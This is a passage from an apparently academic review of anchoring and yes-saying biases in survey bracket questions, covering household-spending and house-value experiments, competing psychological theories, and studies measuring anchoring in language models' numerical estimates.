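Daniel Kahneman remarked in 1993 that "collecting bracket responses without varying the anchors is criminally negligent," and Hurd and colleagues used the sentence as the epigraph to their chapter. Interviewers mostly use bracket questions, also called gates, when a respondent cannot or will not name a figure. If every respondent hears the same first threshold, it influences every answer, and researchers have no answers to a different threshold for comparison.

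Hurd and colleagues followed the advice in AHEAD (Asset and Health Dynamics among the Oldest Old), a 1995 survey of Americans aged 70 or over and their spouses. They randomly divided about 4,900 people into seven groups. Interviewers first asked three groups an open question about how much their household had spent in the past month, and gave them threshold questions only if they did not answer. The other four groups started with a threshold question, such as "Would the amount be $2,000 or more?" The first threshold was $500, $1,000, $2,000 or $5,000, and a higher or lower one followed depending on the answer.

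The estimated median of monthly spending rose with the first threshold. It was $886 when the threshold was $500, $1,090 and $1,326 for the two thresholds in between, and $1,455 when the threshold was $5,000. Across all the groups, mean spending rose by about 18% with each doubling of the first threshold.

These medians combine a threshold's effect on the first answer with its effect on later ones. The answers about $2,000 from people who heard only threshold questions show the difference. Of those who started at $500, 13.6% ended up at $2,000 or more, compared with 16.5% of those who started at $1,000 and 34.8% of those who started at $5,000. All three groups had already considered another number, so even a fixed-point pull could have moved them. The effect on the first answer can be tested only in the group that started at $2,000, where 29.9% said "yes".

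Hurd and colleagues attributed the results to comparison errors, which they estimated to be largest at the first question and smaller at each later one. On this account, the first answer is the least reliable in the series, whereas economists who use the fixed-point model assume it is the only unbiased one.

### The case for yes-saying

Six years later, Hurd and Arthur van Soest reanalyzed the same interviews and reached a different conclusion. They used only the open answers and the first threshold answers, so that no earlier threshold could affect the comparison.

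About a third of the people who heard the open question did not answer it. They may spend more or less than others, so the open answers alone are not a fair baseline. Most of them then answered a threshold question, so van Soest and Hurd could combine the two kinds of answer in proportion. Of those who named an amount, 81% reported spending less than $2,000, compared with 75.1% of those who needed a threshold question and 79.1% of the two combined. Because the survey assigned people to groups at random, those who heard only threshold questions should have matched the combined figure, but only 70.1% of them reported spending less than $2,000.

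The table compares the groups at all three thresholds where the survey allows a comparison. The first row uses estimates from van Soest and Hurd's full model, which gives 79.4% instead of 79.1%. The last row is calculated from their fitted model, using their estimate of how often people would answer wrongly without yes-saying.

| Share reporting T or more (%) | T = $500 | T = $1,000 | T = $2,000 |
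|---|---|---|---|
| Open question first | 82.2 | 51.0 | 20.6 |
| Threshold question only | 83.0 | 58.3 | 29.9 |
| Difference (points) | +0.9 | +7.3 | +9.3 |
| Difference predicted by yes-saying alone | +2.3 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Difference predicted by random errors alone | −3.1 | −0.4 | +2.5 |

The differences at $1,000 and $2,000 are statistically significant. Between 2% and 3% of each group answered neither kind of question, so van Soest and Hurd checked whether these missing answers could explain the differences. They assumed the worst case, in which all the nonrespondents in one group spent more than the amount in question and all those in the other spent less. Under that assumption, the difference was still significant at $2,000 but not at $1,000.

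The result at $1,000 is the hardest to explain by anchoring. This threshold was almost exactly at the median, where a shift has no effect and random errors cancel out, yet the share of "yes" answers was 7 points too high. At $500, a shift or random errors should have produced extra "no" answers, but there were none. Yes-saying would produce the observed pattern. It would make only a small difference at $500 because few people spent less than that and could wrongly say "yes".

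With a single yes-saying probability of 0.176 and no other error, the model fits nearly as well as one that allows any difference at each threshold. The observed answers are about 29,000 times less likely under a model with only random errors, which has the same number of parameters. The table understates the bias because a third of the people in the open-question group also answered a threshold question. Under the model, the surplus of "yes" answers at the $2,000 threshold is about 15 points among people who hear only the threshold question.

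Yes-saying was more common among people who were probably less sure of the amount. The estimated probability of yes-saying was 0.15 for the member of the household who handled its finances and 0.31 for other respondents. It was 0.07 for people who rated their own memory as very good or excellent and 0.23 for the rest. Only the difference between the two memory groups came close to statistical significance.

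Van Soest and Hurd's companion paper adds evidence that people are more likely to agree wrongly when the stated amount is close to what they spend. At the $1,000 threshold, the two formats differed by 10 points among middle-income households, many of which spend about that much a month, and by 4 points among households in the top and bottom quarters of the income distribution. Van Soest and Hurd found that anchoring played only a minor role in the first answer, even in models that allow for this tendency.

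### Are the open answers right?

All of this assumes that the open answers were correct, which there is some reason to doubt. Hurd and colleagues checked them against the Consumer Expenditure Survey, in which the US government adds up household spending from detailed categories. The survey's median for households aged 70 or over was $1,224 a month, compared with $1,000 in the open AHEAD answers and $1,129 among people who heard only threshold questions. The threshold questions raised the reported amounts but also brought the median closer to the better measurement.

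Correcting for yes-saying moves the results away from the Consumer Expenditure Survey again. In Van Soest and Hurd's corrected distribution, 15% of households spend $2,000 or more and 20% spend less than $500, compared with 23% and 11% in the government survey. Differences between the samples do not easily explain why corrected spending is lower, because a larger share of the AHEAD households were married couples, who spend more.

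So the open question may lead people to underestimate their spending. When they have to produce a total, they may leave out bills that they would remember if they were deciding whether they had spent $2,000. In that case, some of the extra "yes" answers would be correct, and the difference between the formats would not be due to yes-saying alone.

This explanation fits the results at $500 poorly. Households with low spending seem to have understated it the most, so a question that reminded people of forgotten bills should have moved many of them above $500, but the two formats gave almost identical results there. Forgetting could still explain the whole pattern if comparison errors at $500 happened to cancel out its effect, but yes-saying explains the pattern without that coincidence. The open answers are also the right baseline for studying whether thresholds change people's answers, even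 when those open answers are wrong, provided that they reflect what people believed before they heard a number.

### Balanced wording, and a book

A direct test for yes-saying is to have people choose between less and more instead of answering yes or no. Hurd (1997), in *Anchoring Effects in the HRS*, analysed an experiment of this kind with about 7,400 people in the Health and Retirement Study, a survey of Americans in their fifties and sixties and their spouses. Interviewers asked homeowners about the value of their house, starting at $50,000, $100,000 or $150,000. Some heard "Would it be more than" the amount, some heard "Would it be" the amount "or more", and some had to choose between less and more.

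In each couple, only the partner who knew more about the finances had already estimated the house's value, in answer to an open question earlier in the interview. These partners only had to remember their figure, and Hurd found no consistent effect of the starting threshold on their answers. The other partners were less certain, and the starting threshold did affect their answers. With the "or more" wording, about 50% of them placed the house below $100,000 when the starting threshold was $50,000, compared with about 38% when it was $150,000.

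Balanced wording reduced the number of high answers. Hurd (1999), in *Anchoring and Acquiescence Bias in Measuring Assets in Household Surveys*, also concluded that anchoring and acquiescence bias can both distort the distributions that researchers infer from bracket questions. According to van Soest and Hurd's account of that paper, the one-sided questions drew many more "yes" answers than the balanced one from the less knowledgeable partners, but hardly any more from the others. This supports the yes-saying explanation, because the threshold was the same and only the opportunity to agree had changed.

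The threshold still had some effect under balanced wording. The estimated median for the less knowledgeable partners was about $90,000 when the first threshold was $50,000 or $100,000, and about $100,000 when it was $150,000. But this median depends on follow-up answers as well as first ones. Someone who thinks the house is worth $95,000 can correctly say it is worth less than $150,000, revise their estimate upward, and then say it is worth more than $100,000. The remaining effect therefore does not prove that the first answers were biased under balanced wording.

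Van Soest and Hurd report a study that found no difference between formats. In it, Frykblom and Shogren (2000) asked students what they would pay for a book called *The Environment*, using open questions for some and yes/no questions for others. They concluded that the problems with yes/no questions in other surveys may come from how researchers frame the survey rather than from the format. The answers may instead have agreed because students have bought enough books to know what they would pay for one.

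### Settled beliefs and vague ones

The quiz questions and the spending survey provide evidence of different biases. If the $500 threshold had shifted people's answers with a pull weight of 0.36, the lower of the two values from Grau and Bohner's first study, about 28% of those who heard it first would have reported spending less than $500. Allowing for yes-saying with a probability of 0.17 reduces this to 23%, but the actual figure was 17%. Whatever produced the extra extreme answers among the Bielefeld students had little or no effect on answers about household spending.

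The most likely explanation is that people's answers vary for different reasons in the two cases. The Elbe has only one length, so if one student says 200 km and another says 700, they differ because they don't know it. Most students could probably have given a different figure on another day. Households, by contrast, really do spend different amounts, and most people have some idea of their own spending. Under the fixed-point model, a pull toward the threshold cannot carry a settled estimate past it, but it can change the answer of someone who has a wide range of possible values in mind. People who know the value they are comparing with the threshold should also make smaller comparison errors.

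This would explain several of the results. Homeowners who had just stated the value of their house were unaffected by the first threshold, and so were students deciding what to pay for a book. Green and colleagues found a strong effect when people valued a public good, and few people have a settled opinion about what a public good is worth to them. But the researchers did not choose their topics to test this idea, and the studies differ in wording, setting and the age of the participants.

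Yes-saying fits the account less well. Hurd found it mainly among people who were unsure, but Grau and Bohner's students were unsure about many of their questions and still did not say "yes" too often. The students were in their early twenties and filled in a paper questionnaire, while the AHEAD respondents were mostly over 70 and spoke to an interviewer, usually by telephone. People may find it harder to say "no" to an interviewer than on paper, or may lose track of a question more easily when they only hear it. No experiment described above varied the setting while keeping the questions the same, so both explanations are only plausible.

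Both biases can also occur together, and then the result depends heavily on the threshold. For a vague quantity with a pull weight of 0.36 in the shift model and a yes-saying probability of 0.17, 84% of unprompted estimates are above a threshold one standard deviation below the mean, but 78% of people will answer "yes" to "Is it more than T?" The shift removes "yes" answers, and yes-saying restores only some of them. At the mean, yes-saying alone raises the share from 50% to 59%. One standard deviation above the mean, both biases add "yes" answers, and the share rises from 16% to 39%. A survey would therefore find a large bias with high thresholds but a small one with low thresholds, which is roughly how Hurd and colleagues describe the earlier experiments.

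## Psychological explanations of the threshold's effect

Psychologists disagree about why a number draws people's estimates toward it. Most of their explanations concern the estimate people give after answering the yes/no question, but each one also implies something about the yes/no answer.

### Adjusting from the threshold

Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from the number and adjust until they reach a plausible value. Someone who has just said that the Mississippi is longer than 70 miles might consider 100 miles, then 200, and stop at 300 because a river could be that long. Many greater lengths would seem just as plausible, so stopping at the first plausible value leaves the estimate too close to the threshold. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) adds another reason for stopping early, a reluctance to give extreme answers.

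On the insufficient-adjustment account, people decide whether the true value is above or below the threshold before they start adjusting. The threshold can therefore bias their later estimate but not their yes/no answer, so this account cannot explain why so many of the Bielefeld students gave extreme answers.

Adjustment also does not easily explain why plausible thresholds affect estimates, as Strack and Mussweiler (1997) point out in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*. They cite a study in which prices from $65,900 to $83,900 influenced estimates of the value of a house listed at $74,900. All of those prices were believable, so people had no obvious reason to adjust away from any of them.

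If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should stop closer to the number. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested this in four preregistered studies with 898 people (*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, 2025). In one, participants estimated river lengths, and half of them had only about two minutes for the whole list. Estimates were higher after high numbers than after low numbers, by 1,629 km under time pressure and 1,507 km without it, and this 122 km difference could easily be due to chance. Across the four studies, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02 (95% confidence interval −0.045 to 0.086).

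Another of the four studies was closer to a yes/no question because people made a choice instead of an estimate. Sixty people saw a block of letters for two seconds and chose which of two numbers was the correct count of the letter "b". Before some trials they read a true hint, for example that there were more than 15. The wrong option was always closer to the number in the hint than the correct option was, but the hint did not make people choose the wrong option significantly more often. The study had 40 fewer participants than planned, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Choosing between two counts also differs from judging whether a count is above or below a threshold.

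### Facts that fit the number

Strack and Mussweiler explain the effect by selective accessibility. When people consider whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, they act as if they were testing whether it is exactly 3,000 miles long. They look for facts that would fit that length, such as the river running from the north of the United States to the south. If the threshold is 200 miles, they may think only of the stretch in Louisiana. These facts are still fresh in their minds when they estimate the length, so the estimate moves toward the threshold.

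The same facts could influence the yes/no answer, because people recall them while deciding how to answer. Among people with only a vague idea of the river's length, this would move the share of "longer" answers toward 50% but not past it, as in the shift model.

People can often answer without such a search. They can tell that the Mississippi is shorter than 25,000 miles without picturing the river. Strack and Mussweiler therefore expected people to answer the comparative question faster when the threshold was absurd, but to take longer over the estimate that followed. They timed 67 students and found both effects. Typical times for the comparative question, converted back from logarithms, were about 7.2 seconds with a plausible threshold and 6.5 with an absurd one. The estimate then took about 4.4 seconds after a plausible threshold and 6.6 after an absurd one. Students who faced a plausible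 threshold had apparently already recalled some of the facts they needed for the estimate, but the times do not show whether those facts favoured the threshold.

In *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, Bahník and Strack (2016) tested whether anchoring depends on which facts come to mind. They asked some people whether the average annual temperature in New York City was lower or higher than 102°F, and others whether it was lower or higher than −4°F. Participants then estimated the city's average temperature in either winter or summer. According to selective accessibility, 102°F should make people think of summer days. This should raise their estimates for winter but not for summer, since anyone estimating a summer temperature thinks of summer days anyway. By the same reasoning, −4°F should lower only the summer estimates.

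| Average estimate (°F) | No threshold | After −4°F | After 102°F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 29.5 | 30.4 | 35.1 |
| Summer | 82.7 | 78.4 | 81.5 |

Only the two predicted changes were statistically significant. If people had adjusted too little from the threshold, each threshold should have drawn both estimates toward it.

The distance between the threshold and people's estimates is another possible explanation, because the threshold that had no effect was always the closer one. In the winter data, a model in which only distance mattered fitted about as well. Bahník and Strack therefore ran another experiment, on summer temperatures. When the 102°F question was also about summer, it raised the average estimate from 82.2°F to 85.5°F. When it was about the whole year, the average was 82.4°F. The threshold was equally far away in both cases, so distance cannot be the whole explanation.

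More direct tests of selective accessibility have not supported it. Harris, Blower and colleagues could not reproduce one of the main findings in its favour (*Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, 2019). They ran four experiments using a test they proposed as a signature of the process and a fifth using a different method, and none produced the expected evidence. They also question the theoretical basis of some earlier tests. Five years after the New York experiments, Bahník himself asked people to compare a category with a number and then name an example from the category. He found that the comparison did not activate examples associated with the number (*Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value*). Röseler and colleagues regard the theory as falsified, though the New York results would then need a different explanation.

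### A distorted scale

Frederick and Mochon argue that a number changes how people use a scale, not what they believe about the thing they are judging. After someone has considered 102°F, 60°F seems cooler than it otherwise would, so a person who remembers New York as mild will choose a higher number to describe the same memory.

This distortion may not affect a yes/no answer, because the respondent does not have to produce a number. But the respondent still has to compare their memory of mild weather with 102°F, and that comparison could change if reading the threshold has already changed what numbers on the scale mean to them.

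Unlike scale distortion, selective accessibility requires only a comparison, not a number. *Variations on anchoring* (Bahník, Houdek and colleagues, 2019) tested comparisons without numbers, using questions such as "Does an elephant weigh more or less than a donkey?" before participants estimated the donkey's weight. According to selective accessibility, people should look for ways in which a donkey could be as heavy as an elephant, which should raise their estimates. The analysis covered 388 people and questions on many scales, including weight, speed and temperature. Estimates after comparisons with a larger object and with a smaller one differed by only about 0.07 standard deviations, and neither kind of comparison had a significant effect.

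When participants instead began by estimating the weight of the elephant or the fox in kilograms, their estimates for the donkey differed by 0.25 standard deviations. This difference almost disappeared when they first imagined the weights of both animals on a numerical scale, as expected if the scale was the problem.

A defender of selective accessibility could reply that people know an elephant is heavier than a donkey without looking for similarities, just as they know that no river is 25,000 miles long. The New York results also count against scale distortion, because thresholds on the same Fahrenheit scale affected some estimates but not others. Neither theory explains both sets of results well.

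### Guessing first and estimating second

Another possibility is that the yes/no answer biases the estimate. Tam (2014) argues in a University of Alberta master's thesis, *The Role of Context-Driven Response Bias on the Standard Anchoring Effect*, that people who find a threshold plausible have to guess which side of it the truth is on, and then give an estimate a little way from the threshold on that side. Tam also expected people to use the two answers about equally often, so after saying "less" many times they would become more likely to say "greater".

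To test this, Tam gave 102 students 38 questions each. Ten were target questions, with thresholds at the median of another group's unprompted estimates. The other 28 were fillers, with thresholds at the 90th, 50th or 10th percentile depending on the student's group. Students with high filler thresholds said "greater" to 22% of the fillers and 69% of the targets, while those with low filler thresholds said it to 86% and 55%. Everyone got the same target questions, so the fillers must have caused the 14-point difference on the targets.

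The later estimates moved in the same direction. They were typically 35% above the threshold in the group with high fillers and 10% above it in the group with low fillers. Treating thresholds as hints would not explain this, because a student who had noticed that most of the numbers were too high should have said "less" more often, not "greater".

Students whose filler questions also had median thresholds answered "greater" to 63.5% of the target questions, although median thresholds should produce about 50%. Tam suggests that "greater" comes to mind more easily than "less". This preference resembles yes-saying even though neither answer was "yes", so a question that offers both directions is not necessarily neutral.

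A habit of balancing answers could produce too many extreme answers in a questionnaire where every threshold is high, but it cannot explain the surplus in Grau and Bohner's first study. Each student saw about as many low thresholds as high ones, so unbiased answers would already have been balanced. Guessing could still explain the surplus, and Tam's theory gives a reason the students' estimates so rarely contradicted their answers. In Tam's experiment, more than 99% of estimates agreed with the answer just given.

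The New York experiment suggests that whether people guess depends on the threshold. If a third of respondents had answered at random, about 65 of the 388 who compared the annual temperature with 102°F or −4°F would have given the extreme answer, but only 7 did. People know more about New York's weather than about the length of the Elbe, but the result fits Tam's view that they guess only when a number seems possible. Such guesses are hard to distinguish from comparison errors, which also become more common as the threshold approaches what a person believes.

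### Do people follow their own first answer?

Grau and Bohner also think that the first answer shapes the estimate, by making people search for information that agrees with it. They divided the estimates by whether the student had first given the extreme answer ("higher" for a high threshold, "lower" for a low one) or the expected answer (the reverse). In their first study, estimates after extreme answers averaged 1.02 standard deviations above the mean for high thresholds and 1.07 below it for low ones. After expected answers, the averages were 0.03 and 0.08 below the mean, a difference that was not significant. Grau and Bohner concluded that some people adjust in the wrong direction, not that people adjust too little.

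But the students sorted themselves into these groups, and people with extreme beliefs give extreme answers. Suppose again that unprompted estimates have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 100, and that thresholds influence nobody. People who say "more than 500" already believed it, and their estimates average 553. People who say "less than 300" average 247. This difference looks like a large anchoring effect. People who give the expected answers average 371 with a threshold of 500 and 429 with a threshold of 300, so among them the effect appears reversed.

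The table compares this calculation with Grau and Bohner's first study. Each figure is the average estimate after a high threshold minus the average after a low one, in standard deviations.

| First answer | Distance of T from pilot mean | Sorting alone | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 1 SD | +3.05 | +2.58 |
| Extreme | 0.5 SD | +2.28 | +1.64 |
| Expected | 1 SD | −0.58 | +0.39 |
| Expected | 0.5 SD | −1.02 | −0.26 |

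Sorting alone would produce an even larger difference after extreme answers than the one Grau and Bohner found, so that difference is not evidence that the answer influenced the estimate. After expected answers, sorting alone would reverse the difference, because it removes people with high estimates from the high-threshold group, lowering its average, and people with low estimates from the low-threshold group, raising its average. The predicted and observed sizes are only roughly comparable, because Grau and Bohner scaled their results by the spread of the students' later estimates, not by the spread in the pilot. But sorting cannot produce the +0.39 they found after expected answers, whatever the distribution of beliefs. The thresholds must therefore have pulled the estimates of students who gave the expected answer, and sorting hid much of that pull.

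Two other experiments support this reading. When Bahník and Strack asked whether New York's average summer temperature was lower or higher than 102°F, 207 of 215 people said "lower", yet the average estimate still rose by 3.3°F. The average excluded the highest and lowest fifths of the estimates, so the eight people who said "higher" could hardly have caused the rise. In Röseler and colleagues' river study, the researchers told participants whether the true length was above or below the number, so participants didn't have to judge this themselves. Estimates were still 1,567 km longer on average for rivers with high numbers than for equally long rivers with low ones. A threshold can therefore shift the later estimate without any error in the first answer.

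### When is it a mistake to follow the number?

On the conversational account, anchoring occurs because people treat the threshold as a hint from a cooperative questioner. People expect questions to be relevant, so a listener asked whether a river is longer than 500 km can reasonably assume that 500 km is a plausible length. As in the Bayesian model, such a hint should change people's estimates and probabilities but seldom their yes/no answers.

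Strack and Mussweiler object that absurd thresholds also shift estimates. They asked students whether the Elbe was longer or shorter than 45,000 km, which nobody could take as a hint, and the later estimates averaged 10,125 km. After a threshold of 25 km, the average was 285 km. But 10,125 km is longer than any river on Earth, and a few students who followed the number could have raised the average even if most ignored it, as Tam argues about absurd thresholds in general.

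Random numbers provide a cleaner test, because they contain no information about the answer. In an experiment that Tam describes, participants added 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and said whether Attila the Hun's defeat in Europe came before or after that year. Those with larger numbers then gave more recent dates for the defeat. In another, legal professionals gave a shoplifter a longer sentence after a pair of loaded dice showed 9 than after they showed 3. A judge has some reason to consider a prosecutor's request for nine months, since the prosecutor may know the case and the usual penalties, but following dice is plainly a mistake.

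However, random numbers do not always have much effect. *Replicating anchoring effects* cites an experiment in which Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis repeated a well-known study of how random numbers affect the prices people put on goods. They found very weak anchoring for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. This result and the reduced effects of random numbers in Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis suggest that thresholds work partly because people think they are informative.

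How far an estimate should move depends on how the questioner chose the number. Suppose a respondent's best guess is 400, and the questioner chose 500 as an independent best guess. If both are usually wrong by about the same amount, the respondent should move to 450. If the 500 came from a random draw, the respondent should stay at 400. People do not reliably make this distinction. Röseler and colleagues note that in studies of advice, people usually give too much weight to their own opinion and too little to the adviser's. The same person could therefore move too far toward a random number and not far enough toward an informed one.

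Jacowitz and Kahneman's thresholds fall between these cases. The researchers deliberately chose numbers that most students would consider too low or too high. A student who assumed that the number was close to the truth misjudged how the researchers had chosen it, but the same assumption could be useful with a forecasting question whose author picked a threshold to make the outcome uncertain.

Such an assumption still does little to justify the extra extreme answers. In the AHEAD survey, it could not even justify a different estimate, because the interviewer knew less about the household's spending than the respondent did.

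## Language models' numerical estimates after a number in the prompt

Researchers can use the two-question procedure on language models with little change. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, asked models whether the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500. Each model answered "Higher" or "Lower", then estimated the number in the same conversation. The results below concern such estimates, not yes/no answers or the probabilities that models state.

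### Samples instead of participants

A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or a piece of a word or number. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore produce different estimates, and researchers treat repeated answers much as psychologists treat answers from a group of participants. Huang and colleagues usually collected 100 answers to each question after a high number and 100 after a low one.

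All of these answers come from one model. Collecting more of them measures that model's response to one question more precisely, but doesn't show whether it responds the same way to other questions. For some models in a pricing study, *Anchoring Bias in Generative AI*, repeating the question added nothing. GPT-4o had an anchoring index of about 0.13 and GPT-4.5 one of 0.06, while each of the other models gave the same answer every time, whichever number was in the prompt.

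A model's answer can stay the same while the probabilities behind it change. With open models, which anyone can download and run, researchers can read directly how likely the model is to answer 30%, 31% and so on. They can also ask the same model the question with a low number, a high number or no number before it, because each conversation starts with no memory of the others.

The best-known anchoring experiments probably appear many times in the text used to train models, so a model asked about African countries in the United Nations might reproduce a published result.

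The number in the prompt can also shift a model's estimate for reasons that matter less in people. The model might copy the number because numbers often recur within a text. It might respond as if the user wanted it to use the number, since developers train chat models to follow instructions. Or it might use the number as a hint, as in the Bayesian model.

The first experiments did not separate these explanations. Lou and Sun (2024) found anchoring in several GPT models in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, but they called the numbers "hints" in their prompt and asked for an educated guess based on the information provided. They warned that the hints might be irrelevant, but a model that moved its estimate toward them was arguably following instructions.

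### The SynAnchors questions

Huang and colleagues built a larger set of questions, called SynAnchors. The language model DeepSeek-R1 drafted the questions, and people then chose which ones to keep and looked up the true values. Sixty questions use the two-question procedure. In the other 40, an irrelevant statement such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" replaces the comparative question and comes before an estimation question, such as one about the weight of a pelican.

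They counted a two-question item as anchored if the estimates after the high and low thresholds differed significantly and the anchoring index was above 0.4. They counted a slot-machine item as anchored if the number significantly changed the estimates and the average difference from estimates given without the number was more than 20%. The table shows seven of the eleven models.

| Model | Mean index, two questions | Items anchored, two questions (%) | Items anchored, slot machine (%) |
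|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.61 | 63.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.46 | 43.3 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 38.3 | 29.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.48 | 48.3 | 20.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.34 | 36.7 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning | 0.32 | 33.3 | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reasoning | 0.28 | 31.7 | 15.0 |

The slot-machine prompts largely rule out two of the rival explanations, because they neither ask the model to use the number nor suggest that it is informative. In GPT-4o, such numbers affected about a third as many items as thresholds did, so thresholds may work partly by seeming relevant, as they appear to do in people. But the comparison is only suggestive, because the two sets contain different questions and use different criteria.

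The percentages are weaker evidence of how common anchoring is, because Huang and colleagues developed the questions to elicit the effect. Their measures of its size also ignore its direction. They took the absolute value of each index, so an estimate that moved away from the threshold raised the average as much as one that moved toward it. For the slot-machine items, they averaged the absolute differences between answers with and without the number, and this average is above zero for any model whose answers vary.

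Copying could also inflate an index based on medians. Suppose a model's unprompted estimates are normally distributed with a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 100, and the thresholds are 300 and 500. If the model repeats the threshold in 40% of its answers and ignores it in the rest, the mean estimates are 360 and 440, which gives an index of 0.4. But the medians are about 303 and 497, which gives an index of 0.97. Readers could take the second index to mean that the model had almost completely adopted the threshold, although 60% of its answers ignored it. Copying cannot raise the share of estimates above the threshold, because a copied answer equals the threshold.

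### Probabilities for every possible answer

A full distribution of answers makes it easier to detect when a model copies the number in the prompt. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) calculated the probability that a model would give each whole percentage from 0% to 100%, then averaged the percentages, weighted by those probabilities. All six models were small and open, and the largest was Llama-2-7B.

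Each prompt included a number, a question about whether a percentage was above or below it, and a request for an estimate of that percentage. The model did not answer the comparative question first, so its estimate could not have been based on an earlier answer of "higher" or "lower".

Valencia-Clavijo kept the classic question about African countries out of the main results to reduce the risk of memorised answers. The other questions were about Asian, South American, English-speaking, EU and French-speaking countries in the UN. Each appeared once with the classic numbers, 10 and 65, and once with another pair 55 points apart, such as 20 and 75.

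The higher number produced the higher average answer in 58 of the 60 combinations of model, question and number pair. This consistency across questions is better evidence than the significance tests, which treat the 101 possible answers as separate observations although they come from the same model and prompt. Dividing each model's mean shift by 55 gives an anchoring index of 0.44 for Gemma-2B, 0.41 for Llama-2-7B, 0.39 for Falcon-RW-1B, 0.19 for GPT-2, 0.13 for GPT-Neo-125M and 0.10 for Phi-2.

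Llama-2-7B seems to have copied some of the high numbers. After a 65, its average answer to each of the five questions was between 61.5% and 65.8%, although the correct answer to one of them, the share of UN members that belong to the EU, is only about 14%. For that question, the average of 100 simulated answers rarely fell outside 63% to 65%, so almost all of the probability must have been close to 65%. After a 10, however, the model's average answers ranged from 18% to 67%. The index of 0.41 therefore combines near-copying of high numbers with a much less regular response to low ones.

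It was sensible to exclude the classic question, which would have exaggerated the same model's anchoring. The model's average answer about African countries was 0.1% after a 10 and 63% after a 65, a larger difference than in any of its ten other comparisons. That difference may not come from memorization of the original experiment, where the difference was much smaller.

Valencia-Clavijo also divided each prompt into four parts and tested all 16 combinations to measure how much the number contributed to the probabilities. In GPT-Neo-125M, the high number usually moved estimates upward but contributed less than the low one. Both can be true because the contribution is an average over all 101 answers, so it measures whether the number made percentages more likely in general, not which percentages became more likely.

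### Confidence, right or wrong

The indexes differ widely between models, and they also differ between questions within a model. In *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, Owusu and Feldman (2026) tested whether a model's confidence predicts how much a number will affect its estimates. They put a slot-machine number before each of 50 questions from the Open Anchoring Quest dataset and did not ask a comparative question.

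The study tested three versions each of Llama, from Meta, and Qwen, from Alibaba, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The versions were a base model, trained only to predict text; an instruction-tuned model, trained further to follow requests; and a distilled model, trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1.

For each question, Owusu and Feldman calculated the model's probabilities for nine possible answers. For Gandhi's age at death, the answers ranged from 64 to 79, and the slot machine stopped on either 64 or 79. Confidence was the highest probability the model gave to any answer when the prompt contained no number. Susceptibility was the total probability that moved from some answers to others when the number was added, so 0.10 means that 10% of the probability moved.

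Susceptibility fell by 0.037 for each standard deviation increase in confidence. Once confidence was taken into account, the accuracy of the original estimate made no significant difference, so the number in the prompt moved confident wrong estimates about as little as confident right ones. The main results held when Owusu and Feldman expanded the set to 99 questions.

Part of this relationship may be arithmetic. If a number in the prompt changes the odds of an answer by the same factor at every confidence level, an effect that lowers a probability of 50% to 27% would lower one of 95% only to 87%. The numbers had the most influence at medium confidence, which fits this explanation. A Bayesian who took the number as a hint would also change their estimate less when more certain, so the result does not identify the cause. It is consistent with the evidence from people, whose settled beliefs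 seem harder to change than vague ones.

High numbers had a stronger effect than low ones, and the difference was significant in four of the six models. Owusu and Feldman controlled for confidence and accuracy, but not for the model's probabilities before the number was in the prompt. A low number cannot move a model far if the model already favours low answers, which may explain part of the difference.

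In the base models, 92% to 96% of the shifts were toward the number. The effect therefore does not require instruction tuning, which counts against the idea that models are just following instructions. In the instruction-tuned models, 78% to 86% of the shifts after high numbers were toward the number, but only 50% to 64% after low ones. The 50% figure is for the instruction-tuned Qwen, whose answers shifted away from the low number as often as toward it.

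In this design, the slot-machine number was always one of the nine answer options, so a model could have copied it. In the published example, it was also the lowest or highest option. When no option lies beyond the number, the experiment cannot show whether the number would move an estimate from one side of it to the other, as it must to change the yes/no answer.

### Where the number acts inside a model

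Two teams have looked for the parts of a model responsible for the effect. Huang and colleagues disrupted the processing of a prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, then restored it one layer and one token at a time to see which restorations affected the answer. Restoring the threshold and the words "higher" and "lower" affected the answer in the early layers but not in the later ones.

The token containing the model's first answer had almost no influence on its later estimate. If this is generally true, the estimate does not depend much on whether the model said "higher" or "lower", unlike people's estimates in Tam's account. But Huang and colleagues examined only six two-question items and four slot-machine items, all of which had already shown anchoring.

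Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 100 questions. They turned each question into a multiple-choice item with nine numerical options, again including the slot-machine number, and the model answered with a letter. The control prompt kept the slot-machine sentence but replaced its number with a string of X's of the same token length, so the sentence itself could not explain a difference in answers. They shuffled the options to average out any preference for particular letters or positions.

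The table shows how far each number moved the average answer, as a fraction of the range of the options. Since the options run from the low number to the high one, the difference between the two shifts is roughly an anchoring index.

| Model | After low number | After high number | Approximate index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | −0.112 | +0.134 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | −0.141 | +0.202 | 0.34 |
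| Llama-3.1-8B, base | −0.035 | +0.042 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | −0.063 | +0.023 | 0.09 |

High numbers were not always stronger here. In the instruction-tuned Llama, the low number had more than twice the effect of the high one.

A model that answers with a letter can't repeat the digits, but it can still choose the option that matches them. The number shifted the odds toward that option. In the base Qwen, a high number reduced the odds of the correct option against the matching one by a factor of about 10 on average, compared with about 1.4 in the base Llama.

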